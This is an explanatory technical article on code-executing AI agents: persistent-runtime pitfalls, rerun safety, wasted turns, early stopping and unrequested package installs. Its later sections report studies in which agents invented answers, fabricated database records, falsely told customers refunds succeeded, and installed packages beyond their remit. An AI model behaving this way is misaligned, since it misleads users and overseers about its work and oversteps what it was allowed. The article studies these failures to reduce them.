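The first two lines run, and `total` is 720. The third line fails with a `TypeError`, because Python cannot use a plus sign to join text to a number. The traceback points to that line, so the agent corrects it and runs the whole block again:

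```python
prices = [p * 1.2 for p in prices]
total = sum(prices)
print("Total:", total)
```

The observation is now `Total: 864.0`. The failed block had already changed the prices to 120, 240 and 360, and the rerun raised them again. After k runs, the total is 600 × 1.2ᵏ. The agent fixed the error that Python reported, but nothing in the new output shows that the prices were raised twice.

In a stateless runtime, neither the raised prices nor the original list would have survived, so the agent would have had to put the data in the block:

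```python
prices = [100, 200, 300]
prices = [p * 1.2 for p in prices]
total = sum(prices)
print("Total:", total)
```

This version gives 720 every time it runs, even in a persistent runtime, because its first line resets the list. A stateless runtime forces the agent to include that line, since omitting it causes a `NameError`. That requirement protects only variables. If the block read the prices from a file and overwrote them with the raised ones, a second run would give 864 in either runtime.

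The agent could also have run just the corrected `print` line, because `total` already held 720. In the sales example, the agent similarly continued from the surviving `rows`. Continuing is harder after an error interrupts a loop that changes a list in place. If the loop raises the first two prices and then stops, the list holds 120, 240 and 300. These add up to 660, or to 792 if the agent reruns the whole loop first. To reach 720, the agent has to work out that only the third price still needs raising.

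### A replacement function that outlives its test

The CodeAct paper contains code that could cause a similar problem with a built-in function. It comes from the worked example about moves on a grid, in which a model tests its program on sample queries. The finished program has to read its data with Python's `input` function, which normally waits for someone to type a line. For the test, the code replaces `input` with a function that returns the sample lines one at a time, and the last line puts the original back. In shortened form:

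```python
lines = ["3", "2 2 3", "4 3 7", "10 1 9"]
old_input = input
input = iter(lines).__next__
# the program being tested goes here and calls input()
input = old_input
```

This is deliberate shadowing, and it has a practical benefit: the model can test the same code that it will submit. Both runs in the example reach the last line, so both restore the original function. If the program being tested raised an error, however, Python would never reach that line. The replacement would stay in the namespace, and rerunning the block would save it as if it were the original:

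| Point in the sequence | `input` refers to | `old_input` refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | Python's own function | Nothing yet |
| After the first run fails | The first replacement | Python's own function |
| After a successful rerun | The first replacement | The first replacement |

The rerun creates a second replacement, uses it for the test and then restores the first replacement rather than the original `input`. A later call to `input` might therefore return a line left over from the failed test. If the first run stopped while handling the first query, the next call would return "4 3 7". Once the lines ran out, a call would raise an error unrelated to the agent's current work.

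Python's built-in `input` function still exists, and `del input` would delete the name that hides it, but the agent would first have to realize what had happened. Putting the test inside a `try` statement and the restoring line in its `finally` clause is safer, because Python runs that clause even after an error.

Wang and colleagues included this example in the prompt for the 647 programming runs in CodeActInstruct. Because they favoured runs in which the agent repaired errors, a model trained on the collection might learn to replace `input` in situations where restoring it can fail. They did not report whether any run left the replacement in place.

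### Hidden state in notebooks

People who use computational notebooks have similar problems. A notebook divides a program into blocks called cells, which share a persistent namespace, and the user can edit, delete and run them in any order. The variables can therefore depend on code that is no longer there. *Plainbook* (2026) presents a notebook system designed to prevent this. In its example, a user deletes a cell after running it, and the variables that the cell created remain as hidden state.

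Pimentel and colleagues tried to run 863,878 notebooks from GitHub, and 24% finished without an error, according to *CRABS*. Only about 4% gave the same results as before. Jiawei Wang and colleagues failed to reproduce more than 70% of the 1,000 notebooks they studied. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) lists cells run in the wrong order, randomness and changes in charts among the causes they identified.

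*Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) reports that 1,203 notebooks, or 7.6% of those collected, ran to the end without errors. Of these, 324 gave different results from the originals. The results may differ because the original users ran some cells twice or in another order, or because the data has changed since.

These figures are poor estimates of how often hidden state causes an error. A notebook can also fail because a package or data file is missing, and the studies do not isolate the share of failures due to hidden state.

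In *FlowBook*, Freund, Berger and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of rerunning cells. One of their examples closely resembles the price increase. A scientist multiplies air-pollution readings by 1.8 to correct for a badly calibrated sensor, changing the data in place, then revises the factor to 1.85 and reruns the cell. The new factor applies on top of the old one, so the readings are now 3.33 times their original values and the chart shows unhealthy air.

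The researchers collected 61 popular notebooks from machine-learning competitions, all of which ran from top to bottom without errors. FlowBook, their extension to the Jupyter notebook software, flagged 203 of the 999 cells as potentially unsafe to rerun. These cells were spread across 48 of the notebooks. The researchers then reran each flagged cell and the cells below it. If a flagged cell overwrote a value that an earlier cell had used, they also tried rerunning the earlier cell.

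| Effect of rerunning | Flagged cells |
|---|---|
| Changed a visible result | 126 (62%) |
| Changed variables but no visible result | 43 (21%) |
| Stored the same values again | 23 (11%) |
| None, because FlowBook had raised a false alarm | 11 (5%) |

In 29 of the 126 cases, the flagged cell's own output stayed the same and only a later cell's output or a file changed. Someone who reran one of these cells and checked only what it printed would have missed the problem.

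### How far the notebook findings apply to agents

*I-PTC* argues that hidden state is less of a problem for agents because their history is linear. Every block, output and error enters the model's context in the order it occurred. Rerunning a block adds a new entry instead of replacing the old one, and an agent cannot delete a block from the record as a person can delete a notebook cell. Findings about deleted cells and mixed-up execution order are therefore weak evidence about agents.

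Even with a complete history, the model can repeat a change. In the price example, the history contains both versions of the block and the error between them, but the model has to infer that the first line of the failed block took effect. The history also includes the code that changed `prices` but not the new values, because no block printed them. In a long task, the harness may have replaced the relevant turns with a summary.

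The usual way to check a notebook would not catch this mistake either. *Kishu* (2024), which lets users return a notebook to an earlier state, describes how people tidy their cells and then run them all in sequence to confirm the result. If a harness replayed the agent's entire history, including the failed block, it would get 864 again. It would get the correct total only if it left that block out.

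The results from Freund and colleagues are more relevant because agents often repeat code after an error. They show that ordinary data-analysis code often contains steps that are unsafe to repeat. They do not show how often an agent would repeat such a step, and the notebooks studied all came from one kind of machine-learning competition.

### Measurements of agents

No published study appears to have counted how often data-analysis agents overwrite variables, use outdated ones or apply a change twice. The closest evidence comes from the 40-step conversations that Ran and colleagues tested. In addition to the two models described earlier, they tested Kimi K2, which got 95% of the values right, and Gemini 3 Pro, which got nearly 99% right.

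Another of their tests gave agents between 5 and 25 variables to manage at once. Three of the four models made no mistakes. Qwen3 Coder got 80% of the values right with 15 or 20 variables but all of them with 10 or 25, so more variables did not consistently make the task harder. The scores in both tests combine every kind of wrong value, so they do not measure overwriting errors separately. Neither test covered how agents recover from a half-finished block.

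In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) classified failures in their related system, Nightjar, which lets programmers put written instructions inside a Python program. A model carries out each instruction by reading and changing the program's variables. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each ran 25 test programs five times, and 99 of the 250 runs failed at least one check. The researchers attributed 88 of these failures to faulty reasoning or arithmetic and only six to an incorrect change to the program's state.

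In one failed run, the model printed a whole network of paper citations but still misread the direction of its links. The low number of state errors is encouraging, but most of the programs were short, and an agent that works with the same variables for dozens of turns has more opportunities to confuse them.

Outdated information can mislead an agent. *StateWise* (2026) found this with written records that coding agents store and reuse in later tasks. In 150 test cases, a basic agent was correct 38.7% of the time. A system that checked and repaired the records before the agent acted raised this to 93.3%. These records are not interpreter variables, and every case contained invalid information by design, so the results don't show how often variables go out of date.

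### Writing blocks that are safe to rerun

Freund and colleagues give a simple rule for avoiding repeated changes. Let R be the set of variables that a block reads from the existing namespace, and W the set that it writes. The rule is that the two sets should have nothing in common:

R ∩ W = ∅

A variable that the block sets before reading it does not count towards R, because its earlier value makes no difference. The rule separates the unsafe version of the price calculation from two safe ones:

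| Version of the block | R | W | Total after two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the raised prices under the old name | `prices` | `prices`, `total` | 864 |
| Begins by setting the original prices | Nothing | `prices`, `total` | 720 |
| Stores the raised prices as `raised` | `prices` | `raised`, `total` | 720 |

The third version is usually the most convenient, because the original data stays in memory and the agent adds only one name. The second list must be a real copy. `[p * 1.2 for p in prices]` creates one, but `raised = prices` does not. Copies of large tables take up memory, and an agent with variables called `prices_new`, `prices_fixed` and `prices_final` may choose the wrong one. Names such as `prices_before_increase` make this less likely.

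The rule also rejects some harmless code. For example, `df = df.dropna()` removes rows with missing values from a table, and running it twice has the same effect as running it once. This is why some of the cells that FlowBook flagged stored the same values again.

Running a corrected block can give the wrong result even when repeating the original block is safe. Suppose a block sets the second number in `[4, 0, 0]` to 5, and the agent then corrects the block to set the third number to 6 instead. Running the corrected block gives `[4, 5, 6]` rather than `[4, 0, 6]`, because the old change is still there. To prevent this, FlowBook does not let a cell change part of an object that an earlier cell created. The cell has to build a new version or, in a data table, assign the whole column.

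Models can follow these rules when software checks their code. Freund and colleagues gave the flagged notebooks to an agent based on Claude Code, along with an explanation of the rules and example repairs. It fixed all 203 cells, and only nine needed more than one attempt. The repaired notebooks gave the same outputs as before. But FlowBook identified each violation and tested each repair, so this does not show that a model would write safe blocks from a prompt alone.

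### Listing and checking variables

A harness can list the live variables before each turn, or offer a function such as `SHOW_VARS()` that lists them on request. The list reminds the model which names exist and can reveal shadowing, such as when `search` appears as a string instead of a function. But a list of only names and types would show `prices` as a list of three numbers both before and after the prices are raised. To reveal the change, the harness would also have to show some values, which uses more of the model's context. May and colleagues' agent made poor use of its surviving variables even when the harness listed them, although the rest of its prompt contradicted the list.

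CaveAgent's system prompt includes a short description of each variable that the developer supplies. These descriptions help the model use the data without printing it, but they can go out of date. The description "prices before the increase" would be wrong as soon as a code block stored the raised prices under the same variable name.

The agent's code can also test its assumptions. If the price block began with `assert prices == [100, 200, 300]`, the rerun would stop with an error instead of printing 864. For data from a file, the code can compare the file's modification time with the time when the agent loaded it. Such checks take little work, but the model has to anticipate what might go wrong and respond sensibly when a check fails. In the Nightjar tests, GPT-4.1 received 323 error messages of various kinds. It corrected the mistake after 62% of them and ignored the error after 18%.

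### Limiting which variables a model can read

Nightjar lets the programmer mark the variables that each written instruction may use. For example, `<prices>` allows the model to read `prices`, while `<:total>` requires it to give `total` a value. The model receives an error message if it tries to look up an unmarked variable or finish without giving a required variable a value.

Restricting which variables can be read would prevent an instruction about prices from using an old variable that happens to have a suitable name. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, attempts to read forbidden variables accounted for 70 of GPT-4.1's 323 errors and none of Claude Sonnet 4's 11. GPT-4.1 had often confused a variable's name with Nightjar's internal reference to an object, so not all of these attempts were aimed at outdated data.

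The restrictions do not check whether a permitted variable holds the right value. An instruction allowed to read and change `prices` could still raise the prices twice, and the final check would accept a `total` of 864 because it only tests whether the variable exists. Nightjar also lets the model change the program's objects in place, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that its safety mechanisms are incomplete. A programmer has to decide in advance which variables each step needs, so the restrictions suit a fixed program better than an open-ended task.

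### Snapshots and restarts

A harness could copy the namespace before each block and restore the copy if the block fails. In the price example, this would return the prices to 100, 200 and 300, so rerunning the corrected block would give 720. It would also restore Python's own `input` function. Jupyter has no built-in way to do this, according to *CRANE-LLM* (2026), which instead tries to predict, before a notebook cell runs, whether it will crash.

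Copying can be fast. FlowBook takes a snapshot before every cell and restores it if the cell breaks the rules. Its total overhead was typically 26 milliseconds per cell. It doesn't copy most of the data in tables until a cell changes that data. The overhead was much higher in a few cases, mainly in a notebook with a 4.3-gigabyte matrix. Like a saved namespace, a snapshot cannot include some objects, such as open files.

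Restoring a snapshot after every error would also discard useful work. *I-PTC* keeps everything a block completed before it failed, so the agent can continue from there. With automatic restoration, the agent in the sales example would have lost `rows`.

The loss could do harm if the block had acted outside the interpreter. In the invoice example, restoring the snapshot after a timeout would empty the agent's list of customers but could not take back the invoices it had sent, so the agent might send them all again. FlowBook can restore files as well as variables, but no snapshot on the agent's computer can undo a message someone has already received.

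The most thorough remedy is to restart the interpreter and rebuild everything. One participant in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) said some notebook errors require this. Restarting and rebuilding can be slow. The notebooks in the FlowBook study took a median of 98 seconds to run from beginning to end, and the slowest took 52 minutes.

An agent can save this step for the end of a task. It writes one script that starts from the original data and contains only the corrected steps, runs it in a fresh namespace, and compares the result with the answer it was about to give. In the price increase example, the script would print 720 instead of 864, which would reveal the mistake. If some steps send messages or make purchases, the script has to leave them out and use their saved results.

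## Unnecessary turns and stopping at the wrong time

A turn is unnecessary if, given the information available at the time, skipping it would not lower the chance of a correct result. Judged in hindsight, every check that found no mistake would look unnecessary. For example, rerunning a finished analysis in a fresh namespace takes at least one extra turn and will often only confirm the answer, but it is still useful because the answer could have been wrong.

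Agents also stop before finishing the work, and sometimes invent a result or falsely report success.

### Types of unnecessary turn

| Type | Example | When the turn is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls that could share a block | Looking up one country's capital per turn | The next call depends on a result in an unknown format |
| A repeated call | Running the same search twice | The first search timed out |
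| Rereading known data | Opening `sales.csv` again while `rows` holds its contents | The file has changed |
| Retrying code that failed | Submitting the same block after a missing-module error | The cause was temporary, such as a busy server |
| Continuing after finding the answer | Ranking every region when the user asked only for the best | The agent has reason to doubt the answer |

Repetition alone is a poor sign of waste. *LAMB* (2026), which studies agents in simulated households, notes that an agent often needs to inspect its surroundings again after changing them. But reheating an object that is already hot achieves nothing. For coding agents, *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) defines a duplicate step as a very similar call with no real change in between, and a dead step as one whose result affects nothing the agent does later. A passing test that leads the agent to stop is not a dead step.

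Counts of repeated text overstate the problem for the same reason. *TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75% of observations in software repairs by GPT-5.6-Luna overlapped with another observation in the same run. In one case, two different operations returned the same list of changes. But rereading a file after an edit also produces overlapping text, and it may be necessary.

### What an extra turn costs

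The harness normally sends the model the whole conversation again on every turn. Let P be the number of tokens in the fixed prompt, including the user's request, and let s be the number that each turn adds, counting the model's reply and the observation. On turn k the model reads P + (k − 1)s tokens. Over n turns, the total is:

nP + s·n(n − 1)/2

The model rereads the prompt and the history on every turn, so doing the same work in fewer turns reduces the number of tokens it reads. Suppose the prompt has 3,000 tokens and the agent takes ten turns that add 500 tokens each. The model reads 30,000 tokens of prompt and 22,500 tokens of history, or 52,500 in total. If the agent fits the same 5,000 tokens of work into four turns of 1,250, the model reads only 19,500. CodeAct's agents generally needed fewer turns with code, which reduces this rereading.

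When the total new text T = ns is fixed, the formula becomes nP + T(n − 1)/2. Each additional turn then adds P + T/2 tokens, or 5,500 in this example, so the six extra turns account for the whole difference of 33,000.

Removing an unnecessary turn saves even more, because its text also disappears from every later turn. Dropping any one of the ten turns saves P + 9s, or 7,500 tokens. The saving is the same for each because an early turn includes less history, but its own text is repeated in more later turns. Position matters when one turn produces unusually long output. A 10,000-token table printed on turn 2 of ten adds 80,000 tokens to later turns, while the same table printed on turn 9 adds 10,000.

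Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the ten-turn run costs as much as 12,000 full-price tokens and the four-turn run as much as 8,025. The longer run is then 1.5 times as expensive instead of 2.7 times. Caching does not change the number of tokens, so the conversation still fills the model's context just as quickly.

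A harness can reduce the number of tokens an agent processes by hiding or summarizing old observations. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* cites research in which hiding them roughly halved an agent's costs, and the agent solved as many tasks as it did with summaries. The paper notes that such methods make repeated reads cheaper but do not prevent them.

### How much to put in one block

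The formula favours long blocks, but a wrong assumption near the start of a block can spoil everything after it. If each of ten steps relies on a guess that is right 95% of the time, all ten guesses are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a wrong guess raises an error that stops the block, the agent loses a turn. Otherwise, the remaining steps process bad data, and the final output may look normal.

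*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies when an agent should check before it commits to an answer. In its simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize, and each check multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. The best policy is to choose a box once the probability that it holds the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

Their coding task resembles the sales example. The agent has to load a CSV file without knowing which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations or whether to skip a line at the top. It can test one of these features, run code that relies on its guesses, or answer. Each test multiplies the reward for a correct answer by dᵤ, and each code run multiplies it by d꜀.

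A simplified case shows how the choice works. Suppose only the separator is unknown and there are two candidates, the likelier of which has probability p. Testing first and then running the code earns dᵤd꜀. Running the code immediately earns d꜀ if the guess is right. If a wrong guess raises an error, the agent can run the code again with the other separator and earn d꜀². Testing first is then better when:

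dᵤ > p + (1 − p)d꜀

With dᵤ = 0.95 and d꜀ = 0.8, the agent should test if p, the chance that its guess is right, is below 75%. If a wrong guess produces a wrong answer without an error, the agent gets no second chance, so it should test whenever p is below 95%. An agent can therefore chain steps whose failures raise errors, but it should stop and check where a failure would not raise one.

In Ding and colleagues' files, the most likely value of each feature was correct about 67% of the time on average. If the three features vary independently, a code block that guesses all three will be right about 30% of the time. Agents that received estimates of these probabilities made better choices than agents that were trained on the task but didn't receive the estimates.

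Using an early turn to inspect the data can also improve the result. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examined 900 runs by three models on tasks with files, tables and databases. The agents could make one tool call per turn, including calls that ran Python, and had at most 20 turns. IBM's Granite 4 Small tended to guess the names of database tables and columns instead of looking them up. It solved one database task in 13 of 30 runs, but in 30 of 30 when the instructions told it to start by looking up the names.

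In a persistent runtime, an agent that stops to inspect a result uses a turn but keeps its variables. If it puts an `assert` statement in the code block instead, it needs the extra turn only when the assertion fails.

### How much work agents waste

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested OpenHands on 93 tasks, such as installing a project's packages or configuring a database, each starting from a bare Linux system. Between 38% and 89% of the agent's actions were unnecessary compared with optimal human behaviour. This standard is strict because an optimal path includes no exploration, so even steps that were reasonable for an agent new to the system count as unnecessary. The results predate the current generation of models.

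In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on customer service, software repair and other tasks that require tools. Another model judged about 18% of output tokens to be waste, meaning that the agent could have left them out without losing useful work. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent's wasted output was longer than the entire output of another agent that solved the task.

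The researchers checked these judgments by deleting text and letting the agent continue. They used Kimi-K3, because its full reasoning is visible, and removed restated information and padding from that reasoning during each run:

| Reasoning deleted | Software repairs solved | MCP-Atlas tool-use tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restatements and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
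| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Much of the agent's reasoning was unnecessary, but the judge sometimes marked text as unnecessary when the agent needed it. In a separate test, deleting the marked text from the first turn of MCP-Atlas tasks lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%.

The deletion tests covered repetition and padding, but in almost all the models, most of the waste came from detours. Zeng and colleagues define a detour as exploration that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out not to help. A reasonable attempt can raise the chance of success even if it fails, so many detours are not unnecessary turns. The 18% figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of avoidable waste. It also measures tokens rather than turns, and padding inside a useful turn adds tokens without adding a turn.

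Waste varied more between benchmarks than between models, and models that wasted less did not generally solve fewer tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) rated 229 successful runs by coding agents as ideal, but 57% of them had redundant steps and 45% had blind retries. Blind retries were slightly less common in 122 successful runs that it classed as lucky, but they wasted 11.4 steps on average in those runs, compared with 2.7 in the ideal ones.

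Repeated calls can signal that a run is going wrong. *CARE-PO* (2026) analysed 183 runs that contained redundant calls. Repeats occurred in 116 of these runs, and 68% of those 116 ended in error. In 76 runs the agent found a useful clue but searched for something else, and 74% of those failed. Preventing repeats might not produce more correct answers, because a hard task can cause both the repetition and the failure.

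### Retrying code that cannot work

In one run from Roig's study, Granite repeated the same mistake until it reached the turn limit. The task was to create a folder with two files in it, and the model left the final closing brace out of its JSON tool call. It received an error message with an instruction to supply valid JSON, then made 19 more attempts. In some of them it changed how it escaped characters or chose a different tool, but it never added the missing brace.

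A message that identified the missing brace might have ended the loop much sooner. Code-acting agents have an advantage here because recent versions of Python report that a brace "was never closed" and give the line number. But a precise message doesn't guarantee that the model will fix the error. In other runs, Granite wrote `\n` as text where its Python needed line breaks, and kept doing so until the run ended. Patel and colleagues saw some OpenAI models make the same mistake with `\n`.

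The harness can also cause a loop. In software repair tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that OpenCode, Kimi Code CLI and OpenClaw started the shell in the wrong Python environment, so imports failed and the agents kept retrying. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout setting that its own runtime rejected. Developers can look for such faults by checking whether the same error recurs across many unrelated tasks.

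When the researchers removed internet access, agents often kept trying to install packages or reach online resources in other ways. They produced much more output, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge considered many of these attempts reasonable. A first attempt may be reasonable, but after several identical failures another is unlikely to succeed. Zeng and colleagues recommend that the harness detect such restrictions, explain them to the model and end the run if further progress is unlikely.

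A few very long runs can account for most of the work. On MCP-Atlas, about 10% of OpenHands' runs produced 73% of its turns.

### Stopping too early

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes two errors in how a run ends. In a termination miss, the agent gives its final answer but keeps reasoning or calling tools. In premature termination, the agent stops before its output meets the task's requirements.

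Agents are particularly at risk of stopping too early on tasks with no obvious finishing point. OpenHands (2026) tested leading models on SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for making software run faster. When the benchmark came out, the best agents achieved less than 23% of the speedup that human experts did. Agents tended to stop once they found a small, measurable improvement. Early stopping explains only part of the gap, because the agents also worked on the wrong file or function about 71% of the time.

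Agents can also leave most of their budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues allowed an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 searches per question on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. The agent used about 14 on average and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. According to the paper, it often stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

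An agent may give up because it has misread the evidence. In one of Roig's database tasks, Granite looked up the tables, wrongly concluded that a necessary one was missing, and saved `null` as the answer. Reporting a problem is better than inventing a number, but this mistake accounted for four of Granite's 11 failures on that task.

### Invented results and false reports of success

An agent that fails to debug its code may save an answer unrelated to the data. Granite had to calculate a region's total order value from a set of CSV files. Its Python failed because of the `\n` mistake, so it ran a one-line program that printed "Hello World", which worked. It then wrote 191.34 to the answer file. That is the sum in a line of the failed code, `total_value = 123.45 + 67.89`. The two numbers look like placeholders, but nothing in the answer file indicates this.

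In other runs, Granite created its own database tables, filled them with a few fake records and calculated answers from those. When a company was missing from the database, DeepSeek V3.1, a much stronger model, sometimes used one with a similar name instead. Roig then tried the task with instructions to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if the company was missing. DeepSeek's average success rate rose from 53% to 88%. The instructions changed two things at once, but Roig reports that they almost eliminated confusion over missing companies.

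False reports of success are common among failed runs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In a typical case, the agent told a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one. Agents made such claims in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in 6% of all runs, since most runs succeeded.

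Only 3% of failures on telecom tasks involved a false claim. In those tasks the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed problems earlier. But only the telecom tasks allowed this check, and they also differed from the rest in other ways.

Advani also examined agents that operated simulated email, shopping and payment applications. The agents reported success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with an explicit status. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the figure excludes 3,120 runs that ended without a status.

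More recent models still make this mistake. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot through direct calls or Python programs. An agent finished by calling `done` and stating whether it had completed the task, and a hidden program checked the result. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's Codex, failed 20 of 75 attempts and claimed success in three of those failures. Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of 38 failures with the researchers' harness and 11 of 41 in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 hit a budget limit before making any claim in 69 of its 75 attempts.

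*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found both problems in ten other models that acted in simulated physical environments. In 65% to 88% of their false reports of success, the agent had made no measurable progress. Some models often used up their steps without reporting, even when they had already reached the goal.

An agent can also overstate how thoroughly it tested work that happens to be correct. If it reports that all tests pass when it never ran them, the user may skip a check they would otherwise have made.

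### Limits, budgets and final checks

A turn limit caps the number of tokens a run can use. With the 3,000-token prompt and 500 tokens per turn, doubling the limit from 20 turns to 40 more than triples the most a run can read, from 155,000 tokens to 510,000. But a limit stops an agent that is nearly finished as well as one that is stuck. A harness can mitigate this by warning the model shortly before the limit and reserving the last turn for a report on what it has and hasn't done.

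A harness can also block repeated actions. Ledger, the system in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, records what an agent has read and changed, and stops redundant commands before they run. It tracks changes so that the agent can still reread a file after editing it. Repeated actions are harder to detect in a Python block, which might open the same file through a function or a variable.

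Liu and colleagues tested whether agents would stop at better times if they could see their remaining budget. After every tool response, their tracker told the model how many calls to each tool it had used and how many were left. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| Tracker | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
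| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as it had with a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. But at a limit of 10, adding the tracker raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents because the agent used more of its budget. These results therefore support the tracker more as a remedy for stopping early than as a remedy for waste. With a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. These were search agents that made structured calls. A code-acting agent would need a budget that covers tool calls as well as turns, since a single block of code can run a hundred searches.

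An explicit final-answer function makes it clear when the agent is stopping and gives the harness a point at which to check the result. The function should also let the agent report failure. Two of the four agent designs in Advani's second data set always reported success when they finished, so their reports did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

The check should examine the files, database or other results that the task was supposed to change. Having another model read the transcript is much less reliable. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service runs, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification, because they tended to judge a run successful when its closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

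For research questions, the agent can compare its answer with each condition in the question. Liu and colleagues built this check into a larger system called BATS, which marks each condition as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. Depending on the remaining budget, BATS then accepts the answer, continues with the same approach or tries a different one.

Developers can also select training examples that show better habits. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, used a judge model to filter out runs in which an agent working in a terminal repeated a failing command, made only tiny changes to its syntax, assumed success without checking or gave up at the first obstacle.

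Adding a final check to the ten-turn example takes one more turn and uses 8,000 input tokens, while repeating the whole run uses 52,500. If the check reliably catches errors that would otherwise force a complete rerun, it saves tokens once such errors occur in more than about 15% of runs. When a mistake would also send a customer the wrong refund, the check is worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

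## Package installs nobody asked for

When a code block fails because a module is missing, an agent can often fix the error with a single install command. That command also changes the environment the user's other programs run in, though the user may have asked only for a number or a chart.

### From a failed import to an install

Suppose a user asks which servers a settings file lists. The agent's code begins with `import yaml`, and the observation ends:

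```
ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'yaml'
```

On the next turn the agent runs `pip install pyyaml`. Pip, Python's standard installer, downloads the package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry that anyone can upload to. The agent then reruns its code and lists the servers. CodeAct's prompt allows the agent to install packages without asking the user, who may never learn about the new one.

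An import error gives the name of the missing module, but pip installs by package name, which can be different. The module `yaml` comes from a package called PyYAML, `cv2` from opencv-python and `PIL` from Pillow. The agent has to know the package name or look it up. People also get these names wrong. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports about 1.8 million downloads a month of an obsolete package called `sklearn`, mostly by developers who want scikit-learn.

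Installing a package is not always the right fix. The package may already be in another Python environment, as in the runs where Zeng and colleagues found that the harness had started the shell in the wrong one. The task may not need the package either, since an agent that imports pandas to read the three rows of `sales.csv` could use Python's built-in `csv` module. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten JavaScript tasks, each designed around a popular package, and ran each one three times. In 21 of the 30 runs, the agent finished without adding any package.

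### When a request permits an install

An out-of-scope action is a change that the user did not ask for and would not consider covered by their request. Whether installing a package is out of scope depends largely on where the agent installs it.

In a throwaway container, a request to run a project's tests implies permission to install what the tests need, because the packages disappear with the container. The agent should still report what it installed, because otherwise a user who runs the same code elsewhere will get the same missing-module error, or different results from a different package version.

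Agents need more caution when installing packages in a shared environment. Suppose an analyst asks for a chart, and the agent is working in the Python environment that also produces the company's weekly report. The analyst's request doesn't give the agent permission to change the report's software. The agent can use a library that is already there, ask before installing a new one, or install it in a virtual environment, a separate folder of packages that leaves the original ones alone.

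Other projects pin their packages by listing the exact version of each one in a file. If the missing package is on the list, the agent can install the listed version, since that is the purpose of the list. Adding an unlisted package commits everyone on the project to it, and upgrading a pinned one may undo a deliberate choice. A request for a feature that clearly depends on a new library implies permission to add it, but a request to correct a label does not.

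Agents rarely add packages to a project's declared dependencies. Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to software projects in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Although 29.5% of the changes imported a library, only 1.3% added a new dependency. These figures are weak evidence about installs on the user's machine, because an agent can install a package to test its work and leave it out of the proposed change. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of unnecessary changes to the environment, including installs, reached 53% for one agent on tasks that involved running or testing code.

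### What an install can change

Most packages depend on other packages, so installing one can change several. The developers of pip used an invented example in a survey about this problem. A user has three packages, tea, coffee and water, and asks pip to upgrade tea:

| Package | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 1.0.0, which needs water below 1.12 | 2.0.0, which needs water 1.12 or later |
| water | 1.11.0 | 1.12 or later |
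| coffee | 1.0.0, which needs water below 1.12 | 1.0.0, which still needs water below 1.12 |

The upgrade meets tea's requirements but may break coffee, perhaps in a program the agent has never opened. Pip can avoid some conflicts by trying other versions of a package until it finds a compatible one. According to pip's *Dependency Resolution*, this search reduces the risk that a new package will break an existing one. But according to the survey page, pip did not take the other installed packages into account when it upgraded one.

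Installing a package can also run its author's code. Some Python packages include a setup script that runs during installation, and npm, JavaScript's main package registry and installer, has a similar feature. Other packages run nothing until the first import, but an agent usually imports a new package straight away. Either way, the code has the agent's permissions, so it can read any file or password the agent can. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in which malicious versions were downloaded over 119,000 times in less than three hours.

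Installed packages are files on disk, so they remain after the interpreter stops. Running `pip uninstall` removes the named package, but it doesn't remove the dependencies installed with it or restore any versions the install replaced. An agent can make an install easier to reverse by first saving the output of `pip freeze`, which lists the installed packages and their versions.

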